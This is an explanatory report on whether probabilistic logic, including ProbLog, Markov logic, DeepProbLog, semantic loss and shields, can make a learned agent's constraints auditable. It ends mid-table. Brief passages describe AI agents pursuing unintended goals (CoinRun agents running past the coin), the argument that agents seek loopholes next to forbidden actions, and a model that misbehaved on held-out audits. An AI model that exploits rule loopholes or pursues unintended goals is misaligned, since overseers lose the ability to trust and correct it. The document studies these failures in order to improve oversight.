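# Can probabilistic logic make learned agents' constraints auditable?

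## What does auditing a learned agent's constraints require?

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses actions based on what it observes, and that learned how to choose through training instead of following a programmer's instructions. Examples include game-playing programs, driving controllers and language models that operate software tools. Most of them store what they have learned in the weights of a neural network, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output, and nobody can check a list of weights against a rulebook. Probabilistic logic is one proposed remedy. Its users write part of what should govern the agent as explicit rules, attach probabilities where the world is uncertain, and usually leave perception and skill to the network. Researchers call such combinations of neural networks and explicit symbolic reasoning neurosymbolic. The aim is for an overseer, a person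 responsible for checking and correcting the agent, to be able to read the agent's limits in the rules and change them there. How well that works depends on where the rules are placed in the system, and on what else has to be true before anyone can predict behaviour from a written rule.

### Policy, reward and weights

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such an agent, lets it act, scores the results and adjusts it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, describe the pieces with a driving agent. At each moment the car is in some state $s$, which it perceives through its sensors, and five actions are open to it: do nothing, accelerate, brake, go left, go right. Its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. In their illustration the policy puts 0.5 on accelerating, 0.2 on going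 right and 0.1 on each of the others. If a neural network computes these probabilities, the policy is a neural policy. The reward is a number that scores each step, and training searches for weights $\theta$ that make the expected total as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all drives a policy with weights $\theta$ might produce.

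This procedure produces no written goal or limit. If designers subtract points for every collision, training shifts the weights towards values that make the car collide less often on the training roads, but the weights still contain no explicit rule such as "do not hit things". The reward is used only during training, so engineers can delete it afterwards and the car will drive exactly as before.

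Language models can now extract some information from a learned agent's weights, which until recently were considered unreadable. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small policy networks, about fourteen thousand numbers for each Atari game, and asked what each network did. Claude named the correct game in 14 of 20 attempts, covering three of the four games. When asked which simpler control task a network came from, it mostly guessed from the network's shape, naming the benchmark with matching inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 runs. A language model did better in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), where it correctly listed a small network's actions after all fifteen opponent histories in 34 of 36 replies. But these networks are tiny, and a list of actions only describes behaviour,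 so an overseer would still have to work out which rule, if any, the actions follow.

### Why a limit is not a goal

A constraint states what an agent must or must not do, while a goal is the outcome its behaviour works towards, whether or not anyone wrote it down. An agent can easily satisfy a constraint while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but mostly ran past the coin to the right-hand end. They had learned something like "go right", which an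 overseer who checked only the rule "avoid obstacles" would not have detected.

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, which separates this failure, goal misgeneralization, from the more familiar one in which designers reward the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to follow a companion, and kept following when the companion took a wrong route and the rewards turned negative. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. This fix is easy, but designers have to spot the ambiguity before they can apply it.

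Current language models show the same gap between what designers train for and what a system learns. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training a model on dilemmas resembling a misbehaviour test reduced misbehaviour on that test, but not on separate audits held back from training. Training on documents about the model's intended character and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour on the audits too.

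A rule that constrains an agent does not determine what the agent does within it. A car that never accelerates towards an obstacle may still drive to the wrong town. The agent's goal can also push it towards loopholes in the rule. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, argues that when an agent selects actions by their results and its preferred action is forbidden, the next-best action will often be a similar one that the rule's wording does not cover. For example, if a car designed to minimise travel time is forbidden to accelerate towards the vehicle ahead, its best remaining option may be to accelerate along the cycle lane.

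The argument applies only if the agent searches for whatever serves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring actions, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. Driving is rich enough, but noughts and crosses is not, because one can list every square that might substitute for the centre. A network that maps camera images directly to pedal positions does not obviously search for anything while it drives. However, reinforcement learning is itself a search for high-scoring behaviour, and if the rule is in force during training, that search ranges over everything the rule permits.

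### Where the rules can sit

Most work in this field places a constraint layer, an explicit set of rules, between a neural policy's output and the agent's behaviour. The network proposes an action, and the layer allows it or changes it. A layer meant to stop unsafe actions or make them less likely is called a shield. The rules refer to predicates, which are named properties, such as "obstacle in front", that are true or false of a situation. A second network usually decides from the camera image whether each predicate holds, a step called grounding. An overseer can read the rule, the value of each predicate at each moment, the proposed action and the action taken. The overseer can't read why the network proposed that action or where it is heading, because that information is only in the weights.

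Alternatively, the rules can be the policy. A decision tree that tests the distance ahead and then brakes or accelerates needs no network to choose actions. *SPOT* (2025) argues for this approach because explanations fitted afterwards to a neural policy can be incomplete or misleading, whereas a person can follow a small tree by hand from input to action. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) trim trees extracted from trained networks and insist that such policies be compact enough to read, "not only explicit in form". Even a short rule can take work to follow. One policy for scheduling factory jobs, from *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), adds up five weighted features of the current workload and, if the total is above zero, favours the job with the most work remaining. Anyone can trace which branch the policy took and which feature tipped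 the total. The reader still has to infer what the policy is for, because a tree lists conditions and actions and need not mention a goal.

Finally, engineers can add a penalty for breaking the rules to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows with the degree to which the network's output breaks a rule. Belle, Benedikt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic and Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that should always stop completely when facing a human. They point out that training balances obeying the rule against fitting the data, so nothing guarantees that the finished network obeys. An overseer can read the rule the designers specified, but can't tell from it whether the network learned to follow it.

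Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, compared the effects of placing the same rules inside or outside an agent's neural network. The rules stated when an agent in a maze may pick up, toggle or drop an object. With the rules outside the network during both training and use, the agent solved 98.2% of mazes, against 88.8% for an agent without rules. When the network had to learn the rules from examples, the agent solved 93.8%, but it no longer consulted the rules when it acted. What it had learned could drift from the rules, and it could try to pick something up when the conditions did not hold. The behaviour stayed checkable only when the rules were outside the network, and Oswald and colleagues add that the rules must also be valid and the predicates correctly grounded.

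### Five tests of auditability

Those conditions suggest that "auditable" means several properties. An overseer can rely on the driving agent's rule "do not accelerate towards an obstacle", for example, only if the rule is readable, grounded, binding, editable and complete. The rule can have any of these properties while lacking the next.

A rule is readable if people can tell what it permits. The sentence about obstacles is readable, but *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) observes that many shields are not. Software computes these shields from a model of the environment and stores them as large tables that list the allowed actions for each of thousands of states. Such a table can block every dangerous action without showing why it is dangerous. To make shields readable, the paper proposes a hierarchy of small decision trees. In its example,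 a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. One tree classes the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the next shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is under 5. Testing whether people then understand the rule correctly requires experiments.

A readable rule may still not be grounded, meaning that its symbols may not track the things they name. In the system of Yang and colleagues, a neural network looks at the scene and outputs a probability, such as 0.8, that there is an obstacle in front. If this network had learned from pictures of cars and gave a low probability for a fallen tree, the shield would apply the rule without error and the car would accelerate into the tree. The log would record that acceleration was permissible because there was no obstacle, which is consistent with the rule but wrong about the road.

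A rule is binding only if it determines what the agent does. A shield that rejects forbidden actions makes a rule binding, whereas including the rule in a training loss only influences the agent. Probabilistic shields fall in between. Yang and colleagues prove that their shielded policy is at least as safe in every state as the underlying policy, according to the shield's own estimate of safety. This guarantee is only relative to the underlying policy, so a shielded car could still occasionally accelerate toward an obstacle.

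Auditing also requires that rules be editable, meaning that changing a rule has the intended effect. Suppose the overseer extends the rule to cover cyclists approaching from the side. In an external layer, the change applies immediately, provided some network can detect the cyclists, whereas changing a rule in the loss requires retraining. But editing a layer can also have unintended effects. Yang and colleagues note that a network trained under their shield will generally differ from one trained without it, since its weights adapt to make the shielded combination score well. A car that has always had a shield to stop it from accelerating may never have learned to hold back without one, so relaxing the rule could release behaviour that nobody has observed. Ringer and Tokio use a sensible procedure for editing decision trees. After each edit, they run the policy again, keep the edit only if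 performance has not dropped by more than a set margin, and record the result.

The last property, completeness, means that the rules cover what matters. The example rule, "Do not accelerate towards an obstacle", does not always prevent a collision, because it permits holding speed. Rieder and colleagues show that if the car at position 3 holds its speed with the object at position 7, it reaches position 5, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two steps. The car could follow a readable, well-grounded, strictly enforced rule and still hit the obstacle, and an overseer auditing for violations would find none. The researchers' shield catches the case because it looks several steps ahead in a model of the environment, so completeness then depends on the model rather than the rule.

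### The case for symbolic layers, and the sceptic's reply

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in favour in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, which reviews 150 papers published since 2020. They argue that current oversight standards mostly check whether an organisation has procedures for managing risk, and never examine the system's decisions. In their view, auditing those decisions requires three technical capacities: verification (proving that the system keeps to a rule), traceability (reconstructing the reasoning behind a decision) and correction (fixing an error without retraining everything). Neural networks alone do badly on all three, because proofs about them become intractable as the networks grow, after-the-fact explanations only approximate the real computation, and retraining to remove one fault can introduce others.

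Symbolic parts give an auditor specific steps to inspect and correct. If a system first names the colour of a bird's wing and then applies a rule to identify the species, an auditor can see whether the perception or the rule was at fault, correct the colour by hand and run the decision again. In one of the survey's examples, a system for extracting data from medical scan reports used a rule-based expert system to check the language model GPT-4. The combined system made no errors in deciding which reports belonged in a study, scoring 1.00 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, while GPT-4 alone scored 0.63.

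The survey's own ratings are more restrained than its conclusions:

| How the system combines network and rules | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network detects concepts, symbolic reasoner decides | Low | High | High |
| Logical rules shape the network's training | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Network outputs become probabilistic facts in a logic program | Medium | High | Medium |
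| Symbolic solver decides, network suggests steps | High | High | Low |
| Language model draws on an editable store of facts | Low | High | High |

Guo and colleagues based these ratings on judgement, not measurements. No design rates high in every column. Probabilistic logic programs, in the middle row, rate only medium for verification because the facts they reason from are uncertain outputs of a neural network. Three of the columns correspond roughly to three of the five tests: verification to binding, traceability to readability, and correction to editability. The survey also marks systems down for poor grounding. It has no column for completeness, although it warns that stores of rules and facts go out of date.

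A readable rule may not describe the system that chooses the actions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this as the "Faithfulness Problem": a system may reach correct answers by a shortcut instead of by the reasoning it displays, and an auditor cannot trust a log if the actual computation departs from the logic in it. The severity of the problem depends on where the rule is used. It is nearly fatal to auditing when the rule exists only in a training loss, because the rule then describes only what the agent was meant to learn. It matters little when a decision tree itself selects the actions, because the rule is the computation, and the main concerns are then the tree's size and the grounding of its terms.

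Most work on probabilistic logic and agents puts a layer of rules around a neural policy. The rules do govern the actions they cover, but how much of the agent's behaviour those actions make up remains an open question. In the maze experiments of Oswald and colleagues, the rules covered picking up, toggling and dropping, while the network alone controlled turning and moving forward. An overseer could trace every use of a key to the conditions that allowed it, but would find nothing in the rules to explain why the agent had crossed the room.

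## How do rules carry probabilities and connect to neural networks?

Ordinary logic does not represent probabilities. The rule "if there is an obstacle in front, do not accelerate" gives a definite answer once we know whether there is an obstacle, but a neural network processing a camera image can only output a number such as 0.8. To use that number, a system needs a definition of what it means for a statement to be probably true and a way to calculate how probable its consequences are. Researchers have proposed several such definitions and methods since the 1980s. The differences matter to an overseer because a number beside a rule may be a probability, a weight or a degree of truth, and each affects the system's behavior differently.

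### Probabilities on sentences

*Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) defines the probability of a sentence as the sum of the probabilities of the possible worlds in which it is true, a definition that much later work shares. A possible world is a consistent way things might be, in which every sentence is either true or false. The probabilities of the worlds add up to 1 because exactly one world is the actual one. If every sentence has probability 0 or 1, this reduces to ordinary logic.

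The difficulty is that people can usually put numbers on sentences but not on whole worlds. Suppose a car is accelerating, and an engineer gives probability 0.8 to "there is an obstacle in front" and 0.9 to "if there is an obstacle, the car will crash". Logic reads the "if" weakly. The second sentence is false only when there is an obstacle and no crash, so it is true in every world without an obstacle. Writing $P$ for the obstacle, $Q$ for the crash and $P \supset Q$ for the conditional, Nilsson derived these limits:

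$$p(P \supset Q) + p(P) - 1 \;\le\; p(Q) \;\le\; p(P \supset Q)$$

The probability of a crash therefore lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The engineer's two numbers can't narrow it further because they don't specify how often the car crashes when nothing is in front of it. Some pairs of numbers are also inconsistent. If the obstacle has probability 0.8, the conditional must have a probability of at least 0.2, since it holds in every world without an obstacle. Giving it 0.1 would be a contradiction. Nilsson suggested moving inconsistent numbers to a nearby consistent set, which would keep the system running but with probabilities that nobody had written.

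One way to get a single answer is to choose the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least information to what the engineer stated. Here it gives a crash probability of 0.8 by splitting the obstacle-free worlds evenly between crashing and not crashing, which is implausible for a car on an empty road. Computation was also a problem, because $L$ sentences can produce up to $2^L$ kinds of world, and Nilsson expected the direct methods to become impractical at around a dozen sentences.

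Later researchers looked for compact notations that determine the whole probability distribution over worlds, so that every question has one answer. Much of this work became known as statistical relational learning, the study of probabilistic models of objects and their relations, such as which genes interact or which professor advises which student. ProbLog and Markov logic both come from this field, but they attach numbers to different things.

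### Four worlds in ProbLog

ProbLog extends Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, describe its central idea, which they trace to work by Taisuke Sato in 1995. The probabilities go on facts. Each such fact is true with its stated probability, independently of all the others, and the rules then determine everything else. The driving example becomes a program of four lines:

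```
0.8 :: obstacle.
0.9 :: impact.
accelerate.
crash :- obstacle, accelerate, impact.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The fact `impact` stands for whatever decides whether accelerating at an obstacle actually ends in a crash, such as whether a pedestrian jumps clear. (ProbLog also lets programmers write the 0.9 directly on the rule, as a shorthand for the same thing.) With two uncertain facts there are four possible worlds, and the probability of each is a product:

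| Obstacle | Impact | Probability of the world | Crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | No |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | No |
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | No |

The car crashes in only one of these worlds, so the probability of a crash is 0.72. In general, if $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of probabilistic facts, $F$ the subset that is true in a given world, and $p_i$ the probability of fact $i$, then

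$$P(w_F) = \prod_{i \in F} p_i \prod_{i \in \mathcal{F} \setminus F} (1 - p_i)$$

and the probability of any conclusion is the sum of $P(w_F)$ over the worlds where the rules derive it.

ProbLog gives one number where the engineer's sentences gave a range because it makes two extra assumptions. It treats anything the rules cannot derive as false, so a crash without an obstacle has probability zero. It also treats the facts as independent. An overseer has to check both assumptions against actual road conditions. If the car can also skid on ice, the program leaves that out until somebody adds a rule for it. If fog makes obstacles more common and impacts harder to avoid, multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 is wrong. When the dependence between them is unknown, those two figures only place the crash probability between 0.7 and 0.8. A programmer who notices the dependence can fix this by adding fog as a separate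 fact and writing rules for its effects.

Listing every world soon becomes impractical, since each new fact doubles their number. ProbLog instead looks for proofs, which are sets of facts that suffice for a conclusion. Kimmig and colleagues illustrate this by finding the probability that point c connects to point d in a network of six uncertain links. The connection exists in 40 of the 64 worlds but has only two proofs. One is the direct link, with probability 0.9, and the other is a detour through e, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding these would give an impossible probability of 1.3, because worlds containing both routes would count twice. The correct sum adds the detour only for worlds where the direct link is missing, which gives 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.94.

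Current versions of ProbLog avoid this double counting through knowledge compilation, which translates the program into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates arranged so that no world counts twice. Replacing each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition gives the probability. This takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but the circuit can be very large.

Proofs also help an overseer see why the system put the risk of a crash at 0.72. The figure depends on `obstacle`, `accelerate` and `impact`, and the overseer can look up the number for each. Editing the program takes care, however. Kimmig and colleagues point out that two copies of the same probabilistic fact count as two separate random variables. Accidentally duplicating the line `0.9 :: impact` would raise the chance of an impact to 0.99 and the chance of a crash to 0.79, even though the copy adds no information about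 the road.

ProbLog rules can also be read causally, which lets us ask what would happen if the car did something else. In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) give the example of smokers, who tend to carry matches. Finding matches in someone's pocket makes it more likely that they smoke, but putting matches there does not make them a smoker. They show that a ProbLog rule can mean "these conditions cause this result", and that the standard semantics then answers questions about interventions correctly, as long as the program has no loop that passes through a negation (for example, Anna answers the door if Kilian does not, and Kilian answers it if Anna does not). The driving program has no such loop, so an overseer can delete the line `accelerate`, run the program again and see the crash probability fall to zero. That result is right for this program but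 too optimistic for a real car that is already moving.

### Why a Markov logic weight cannot be read alone

Markov logic puts a number on each formula instead of on facts. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, wanted to soften logical rules so that a world that breaks one becomes less probable but not impossible. A Markov logic network is a set of formulas $F_i$ with weights $w_i$, and the probability of a world $x$ is

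$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\right)$$

Here $n_i(x)$ is the number of ways to fill in the variables of formula $i$ with objects so that the formula is true in $x$, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all worlds add up to 1.

Take the single formula "if there is an obstacle, do not accelerate", with weight 1.5, and suppose there is an obstacle. A world in which the car holds back satisfies the formula and scores $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$. A world in which it accelerates breaks the formula and scores $e^0 = 1$. The probability of accelerating is therefore

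$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.5}} \approx 0.18$$

So far the weight can be read as the logarithm of the odds in favour of obeying the rule, which are about 4.5 to 1.

Now an engineer adds a second formula, "if the driver is late, accelerate", with weight 2, and leaves the first one alone. For a late driver facing an obstacle, every world breaks one of the two formulas. Accelerating satisfies the new one and scores $e^2 \approx 7.39$, while holding back satisfies the old one and scores 4.48. The probability of accelerating becomes

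$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1.5}} \approx 0.62$$

The rule against accelerating still has a weight of 1.5, so an overseer who checked only that line would find it unchanged. To bring the probability that a late driver accelerates back to 0.18, someone would have to raise the weight to 3.5, which makes sense only to a person who knows about the other formula. Richardson and Domingos acknowledge that a weight gives the log-odds of a formula only "other things being equal", and that once formulas share variables, it is often impossible to change the truth of one while holding the others fixed.

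A weight's effect also depends on how many objects are in the scene, because $n_i(x)$ is a count. Suppose the formula covers every nearby vehicle, and three of them are close. Accelerating then breaks the rule three times, and with no other formulas its probability drops to $1/(1 + e^{4.5})$, or about 0.01. The weight can even change the probability that an obstacle exists. Before any observation, a model with no formulas gives an obstacle probability 0.5, but the single rule about accelerating lowers this to 0.38, because there are more ways to obey the rule when no obstacle exists. Rückschloß and Weitkämper conclude that finite weights "lack an intuitive interpretation". In their doorbell example, they give equal weights to "Kilian answers if Anna does not" and "Anna answers if Kilian does not". Anna and Kilian then go to the door together with probability 4/13, though the rules were meant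 to describe one person answering so that the other doesn't have to.

Richardson and Domingos recommend that people specify how often each formula should hold and let an algorithm find the weights that produce those frequencies, instead of choosing weights by hand. This gives an overseer probabilities to read, but they are probabilities of conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" part is false. If there is an obstacle ahead only 5% of the time, "if there is an obstacle, do not accelerate" holds at least 95% of the time, even for a car that accelerates at every obstacle it meets. An overseer therefore needs to query the model for the probability of accelerating given an obstacle.

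An infinite weight is a safer way to set an absolute limit, because it gives probability zero to every world that breaks the formula, however large the finite weights on other formulas. If the obstacle rule has an infinite weight and no other absolute rule conflicts with it, a late driver never accelerates at an obstacle, and the overseer can check this from one line.

Markov logic has an advantage when rules come from several people who disagree. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers from their university department to write formulas describing it, such as "students are not professors" and "each student has at most one advisor". The merged set of 96 formulas was inconsistent. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the set would have been useless. A Markov logic network instead assigns higher probability to worlds that break fewer or lower-weight formulas. Combining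 traffic law, a company's written policy and a passenger's preferences would probably produce contradictions too.

*Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (Lee and Wang, 2016) puts weights on the rules of a logic program and shows that the resulting language can express both Markov logic networks and ProbLog programs. In one example, a database lists a bird called Jo as resident, another lists Jo as migratory, and a rule forbids being both. If both entries are absolute, Jo is certainly a bird. If the entries instead have weights of 2 and 1, the probability that Jo is a bird falls to 0.91, because a world in which Jo is not a bird becomes possible. Giving any absolute rule a finite weight can make new worlds possible in the same way, so it is worth checking which ones appear as well as how the main probabilities change.

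### Programs that make random choices

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two additions. It can make random choices, and it can condition on an observation, which means keeping only the ways the program could have run that agree with what someone saw. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and an observer wants to know whether a driver who accelerated was late:

```
late = flip(0.25)
if late:  accelerate = flip(0.6)
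else:     accelerate = flip(0.1)
observe(accelerate)
return late
```

`flip(0.25)` returns true a quarter of the time. The simplest way to estimate the answer is to run the program many times and discard the runs that contradict the observation. In a thousand runs, about 250 drivers are late and 150 of those accelerate, while 750 are on time and 75 of those accelerate. That leaves 225 runs, of which 150 have a late driver, so the answer is about 0.67. The code describes how lateness leads to acceleration, and conditioning on acceleration lets us infer how likely it is that the driver is late.

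ProbLog can handle an example this small, but general probabilistic programming languages also allow loops, recursion, continuous quantities such as speed, and functions that take other functions as inputs. *Church (2012)* presents one such language, built on Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. *Bachelor's thesis on generative probabilistic programming* (2016), which compares Church with two other languages, explains that a program in such a language both models how the data arise and produces samples from that model when it runs. Church also allows one conditioned query inside another, which is convenient for modelling a driver who is guessing what another driver believes. Gen, developed at MIT, works within the Julia language and lets users write their own inference procedures. Pyro, which began at Uber, works within Python and connects to the neural-network library PyTorch.

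A reader can see in the code which causes the programmer considered, in what order they act, and how likely each choice is. If the programmer assumed that only late drivers accelerate at an obstacle, a reader can find that assumption and object to it. The conclusions are harder to see. The figure 0.67 depends on every line of the program but isn't written anywhere in it. Raising the 0.1 for punctual drivers to 0.3 lowers the probability that this driver was late to 0.4, even though the lines about late drivers stay the same. An overseer has to run the program to find out what an edit does.

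In a large model the answer is usually an approximation, because discarding runs that don't match the observation wastes nearly all the work when the observation is rare. The approximation can be poor even if every line of the model is right, so a user of Gen or Pyro may need to audit the inference procedure as well as the model. When a neural network supplies the probability in a `flip`, the code shows which network it came from and how the program uses it, but not why the network produced that value.

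### Neural predicates

For a system that sees through a camera, some of the probabilities have to come from a network, since nobody can write down in advance how likely an obstacle is in each image. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, extended ProbLog with a small change that makes this possible. A neural predicate is a predicate whose probability is the output of a neural network. In the driving program, the line `0.8 :: obstacle` would become

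```
nn(camera_net, [Image]) :: obstacle(Image).
```

When an image arrives, DeepProbLog runs the network on it, puts the output in place of the `nn(...)` term, and continues exactly as ProbLog would.

The standard example uses handwritten digits. A network takes an image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and a single rule defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits. Manhaeve and colleagues show how the system finds the probability that two images add up to 1. Suppose the network gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. The sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 1 and 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for a total of 0.50. A reader can see that nearly all of this total comes from reading the digits as 0 and 1, and can check the network's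 probabilities for each image separately.

The rule also helps to train the network. The training examples consist of pairs of images and their sums, with no labels for individual digits. The circuit that computes the probability of a sum can also compute how much that probability would change if each network output changed slightly. Training passes these derivatives back into the network and adjusts its weights to make the correct sums more probable:

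$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -\frac{1}{P} \sum_{j} \frac{\partial P}{\partial n_j}\,\frac{\partial n_j}{\partial w}$$

In this equation $P$ is the probability of the correct sum, $\mathcal{L} = -\log P$ is the training loss, $n_j$ is one of the network's outputs and $w$ is one of its weights. Inside the sum, the first factor comes from the logic program and the second from ordinary neural-network training. In the driving program, the crash probability rises by 0.9 times any increase in the obstacle's probability. If the car accelerated and crashed in a training record, training will raise the network's estimate that the image contained an obstacle, even though nobody labelled it. The network learns what to call an obstacle from the consequences, which saves labelling work but does not ensure that the symbol means what its name suggests.

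Because perception and rules are separate, engineers can change one and keep the other. Manhaeve and colleagues report that a system trained on single digits can add numbers with several digits without further training, since only the rules have to change. The learned probabilities in the program can be readable too. In another version of the task, they corrupted some of the sums and added the fact "this label is noise" with an unknown probability. Training was meant to estimate the fraction of bad labels, which would then appear in the program as a single number.

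DeepProbLog uses first-order logic, so its rules can contain variables, and one rule can cover any image or any vehicle. Many other methods accept only propositional logic, which deals with a fixed list of yes-or-no statements. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) treats this as the main difference between DeepProbLog and semantic loss, a method for using rules in training. The advantage is mainly in expression, since the overseer reads a shorter version of the rules than the computer works on. Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues explain in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape* that DeepProbLog and Markov logic both replace the variables with actual objects before calculating anything, which typically produces a large propositional formula.

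### Rules that exist only during training

Semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, penalises a network during training for outputs that are likely to break a rule. If the network gives probability $p_i$ to each yes-or-no output $X_i$, the penalty for a rule $\alpha$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$-\log \sum_{x \text{ satisfies } \alpha} \;\; \prod_{i:\, X_i \text{ true in } x} p_i \prod_{i:\, X_i \text{ false in } x} (1 - p_i)$$

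ProbLog computes the same sum, adding up the probabilities of all the worlds in which the rule holds. Suppose a driving network outputs 0.8 for "obstacle" and 0.5 for "accelerate", and the rule forbids both together. The probability of breaking the rule is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of keeping it is 0.6 and the penalty is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$. If training lowers "accelerate" to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.08. But if it lowers "obstacle" to 0.1 and leaves "accelerate" at 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.05. The rule alone would therefore slightly favour a network that overlooks the obstacle, and only the rest of the training data, such as images with labelled obstacles, can counteract this.

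Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on a puzzle in which a network marks the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. The rule required the marked connections to form a valid path. A network trained without the rule produced a valid path for 6.99% of test examples, and adding semantic loss raised this to 69.89%. The share of completely correct answers rose from 5.62% to 28.51%. In a second task, predicting how people rank four kinds of sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.72% to 55.28%.

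These are large improvements, and Xu and colleagues deliberately used simple networks and difficult rules. But about 30% of the grid answers still broke the rule. When a rule exists only in the training loss, the running system contains nothing that can block violations and no rule that an overseer can read or edit. An overseer can only test the network on many examples and count its violations.

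The same is true when engineers train a network to imitate a "teacher" that obeys the rules, another approach that Oneto, Navarin and colleagues describe in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*. The teacher applies the rules explicitly, but the deployed network has only learned to behave like the teacher.

Some training penalties use fuzzy logic instead of probability. A fuzzy truth value, like a probability, is a number between 0 and 1, but it measures how true a statement is rather than how likely it is to be true. An obstacle six metres away might be "close" to degree 0.7 even when the exact distance is known. A probability of 0.7 that there is an obstacle means that the system does not know whether one is there, though it either is or is not. Fenske and colleagues formally describe the fuzzy value as a graded membership and the probability as an average over cases in which the statement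 is either true or false.

Fuzzy truth values and probabilities behave differently in rules. In a common form of fuzzy logic, "and" means multiplication, so if "the obstacle is close" has truth value 0.7, "the obstacle is close and not close" has truth value 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. That may reasonably describe a borderline distance, but the probability that an obstacle both is and is not there is zero. A designer who feeds a network's probability of 0.7 into a fuzzy rule treats uncertainty about the facts as a borderline case. Oneto and colleagues warn that "partially true" statements need careful interpretation when people rely on them for high-stakes decisions.

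Engineers use fuzzy logic because it takes little computation. It replaces each logical connective with a simple arithmetic operation and does not need to consider possible worlds. Logic Tensor Networks, a well-known neurosymbolic system, works this way. However, the penalty can depend on a rule's wording. Xu and colleagues tried two reasonable fuzzy versions of "exactly one of these ten digits is correct". One had the value 1 whatever the network's output, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither was useful for training. Semantic loss gives the same penalty for any two logically equivalent wordings, so people maintaining a set of rules can tidy up the wording of a rule without changing what the network learns.

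### Rules built into the architecture

The alternative is to make the rule part of the calculation that produces the output. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed a final layer for neural networks that gives probability zero to every output that breaks the rule. In outline, the layer takes the network's distribution over possible outputs, removes those that the rule forbids, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

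$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, c(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\, c(x, y')}$$

Here $q$ is the network's own distribution over outputs $y$ for an input $x$, and $c$ is 1 if the output obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. The layer is also active during training, so the network learns to choose well among the permitted outputs. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on tasks that included pathfinding and preference learning, the kinds of problem where semantic loss had left many violations. The layer's outputs satisfied the rules in every case, and it was more accurate than the competing neurosymbolic methods.

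The driving network from the semantic loss example, which gave 0.8 to "obstacle" and 0.5 to "accelerate", shows what this guarantee covers. If the two are treated as independent, the forbidden combination has probability 0.4. Removing it and rescaling leaves a probability of 2/3 for "obstacle, hold back", 1/6 for "no obstacle, accelerate" and 1/6 for "no obstacle, hold back". The system can never output "obstacle" and "accelerate" together, but it can still accelerate towards a real obstacle if it also outputs that the road is clear. The rule has also reduced the probability of an obstacle from 0.8 to 0.67, although the camera image is the same. Engineers can avoid this side effect by treating the obstacle estimate as fixed and letting the rule change only the choice of action, as probabilistic shields do.

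DeepProbLog also keeps its rules in the running system, but it uses them to derive every answer from the network's outputs. The rules restrict an agent only if those answers affect which actions it takes. For example, a DeepProbLog program that computes a crash probability of 0.72 does not prevent anything unless another component uses that probability to choose an action.

| Method | Is the rule present when the system runs? | Can the output break the rule? | What can an overseer inspect at run time? |
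|---|---|---|---|
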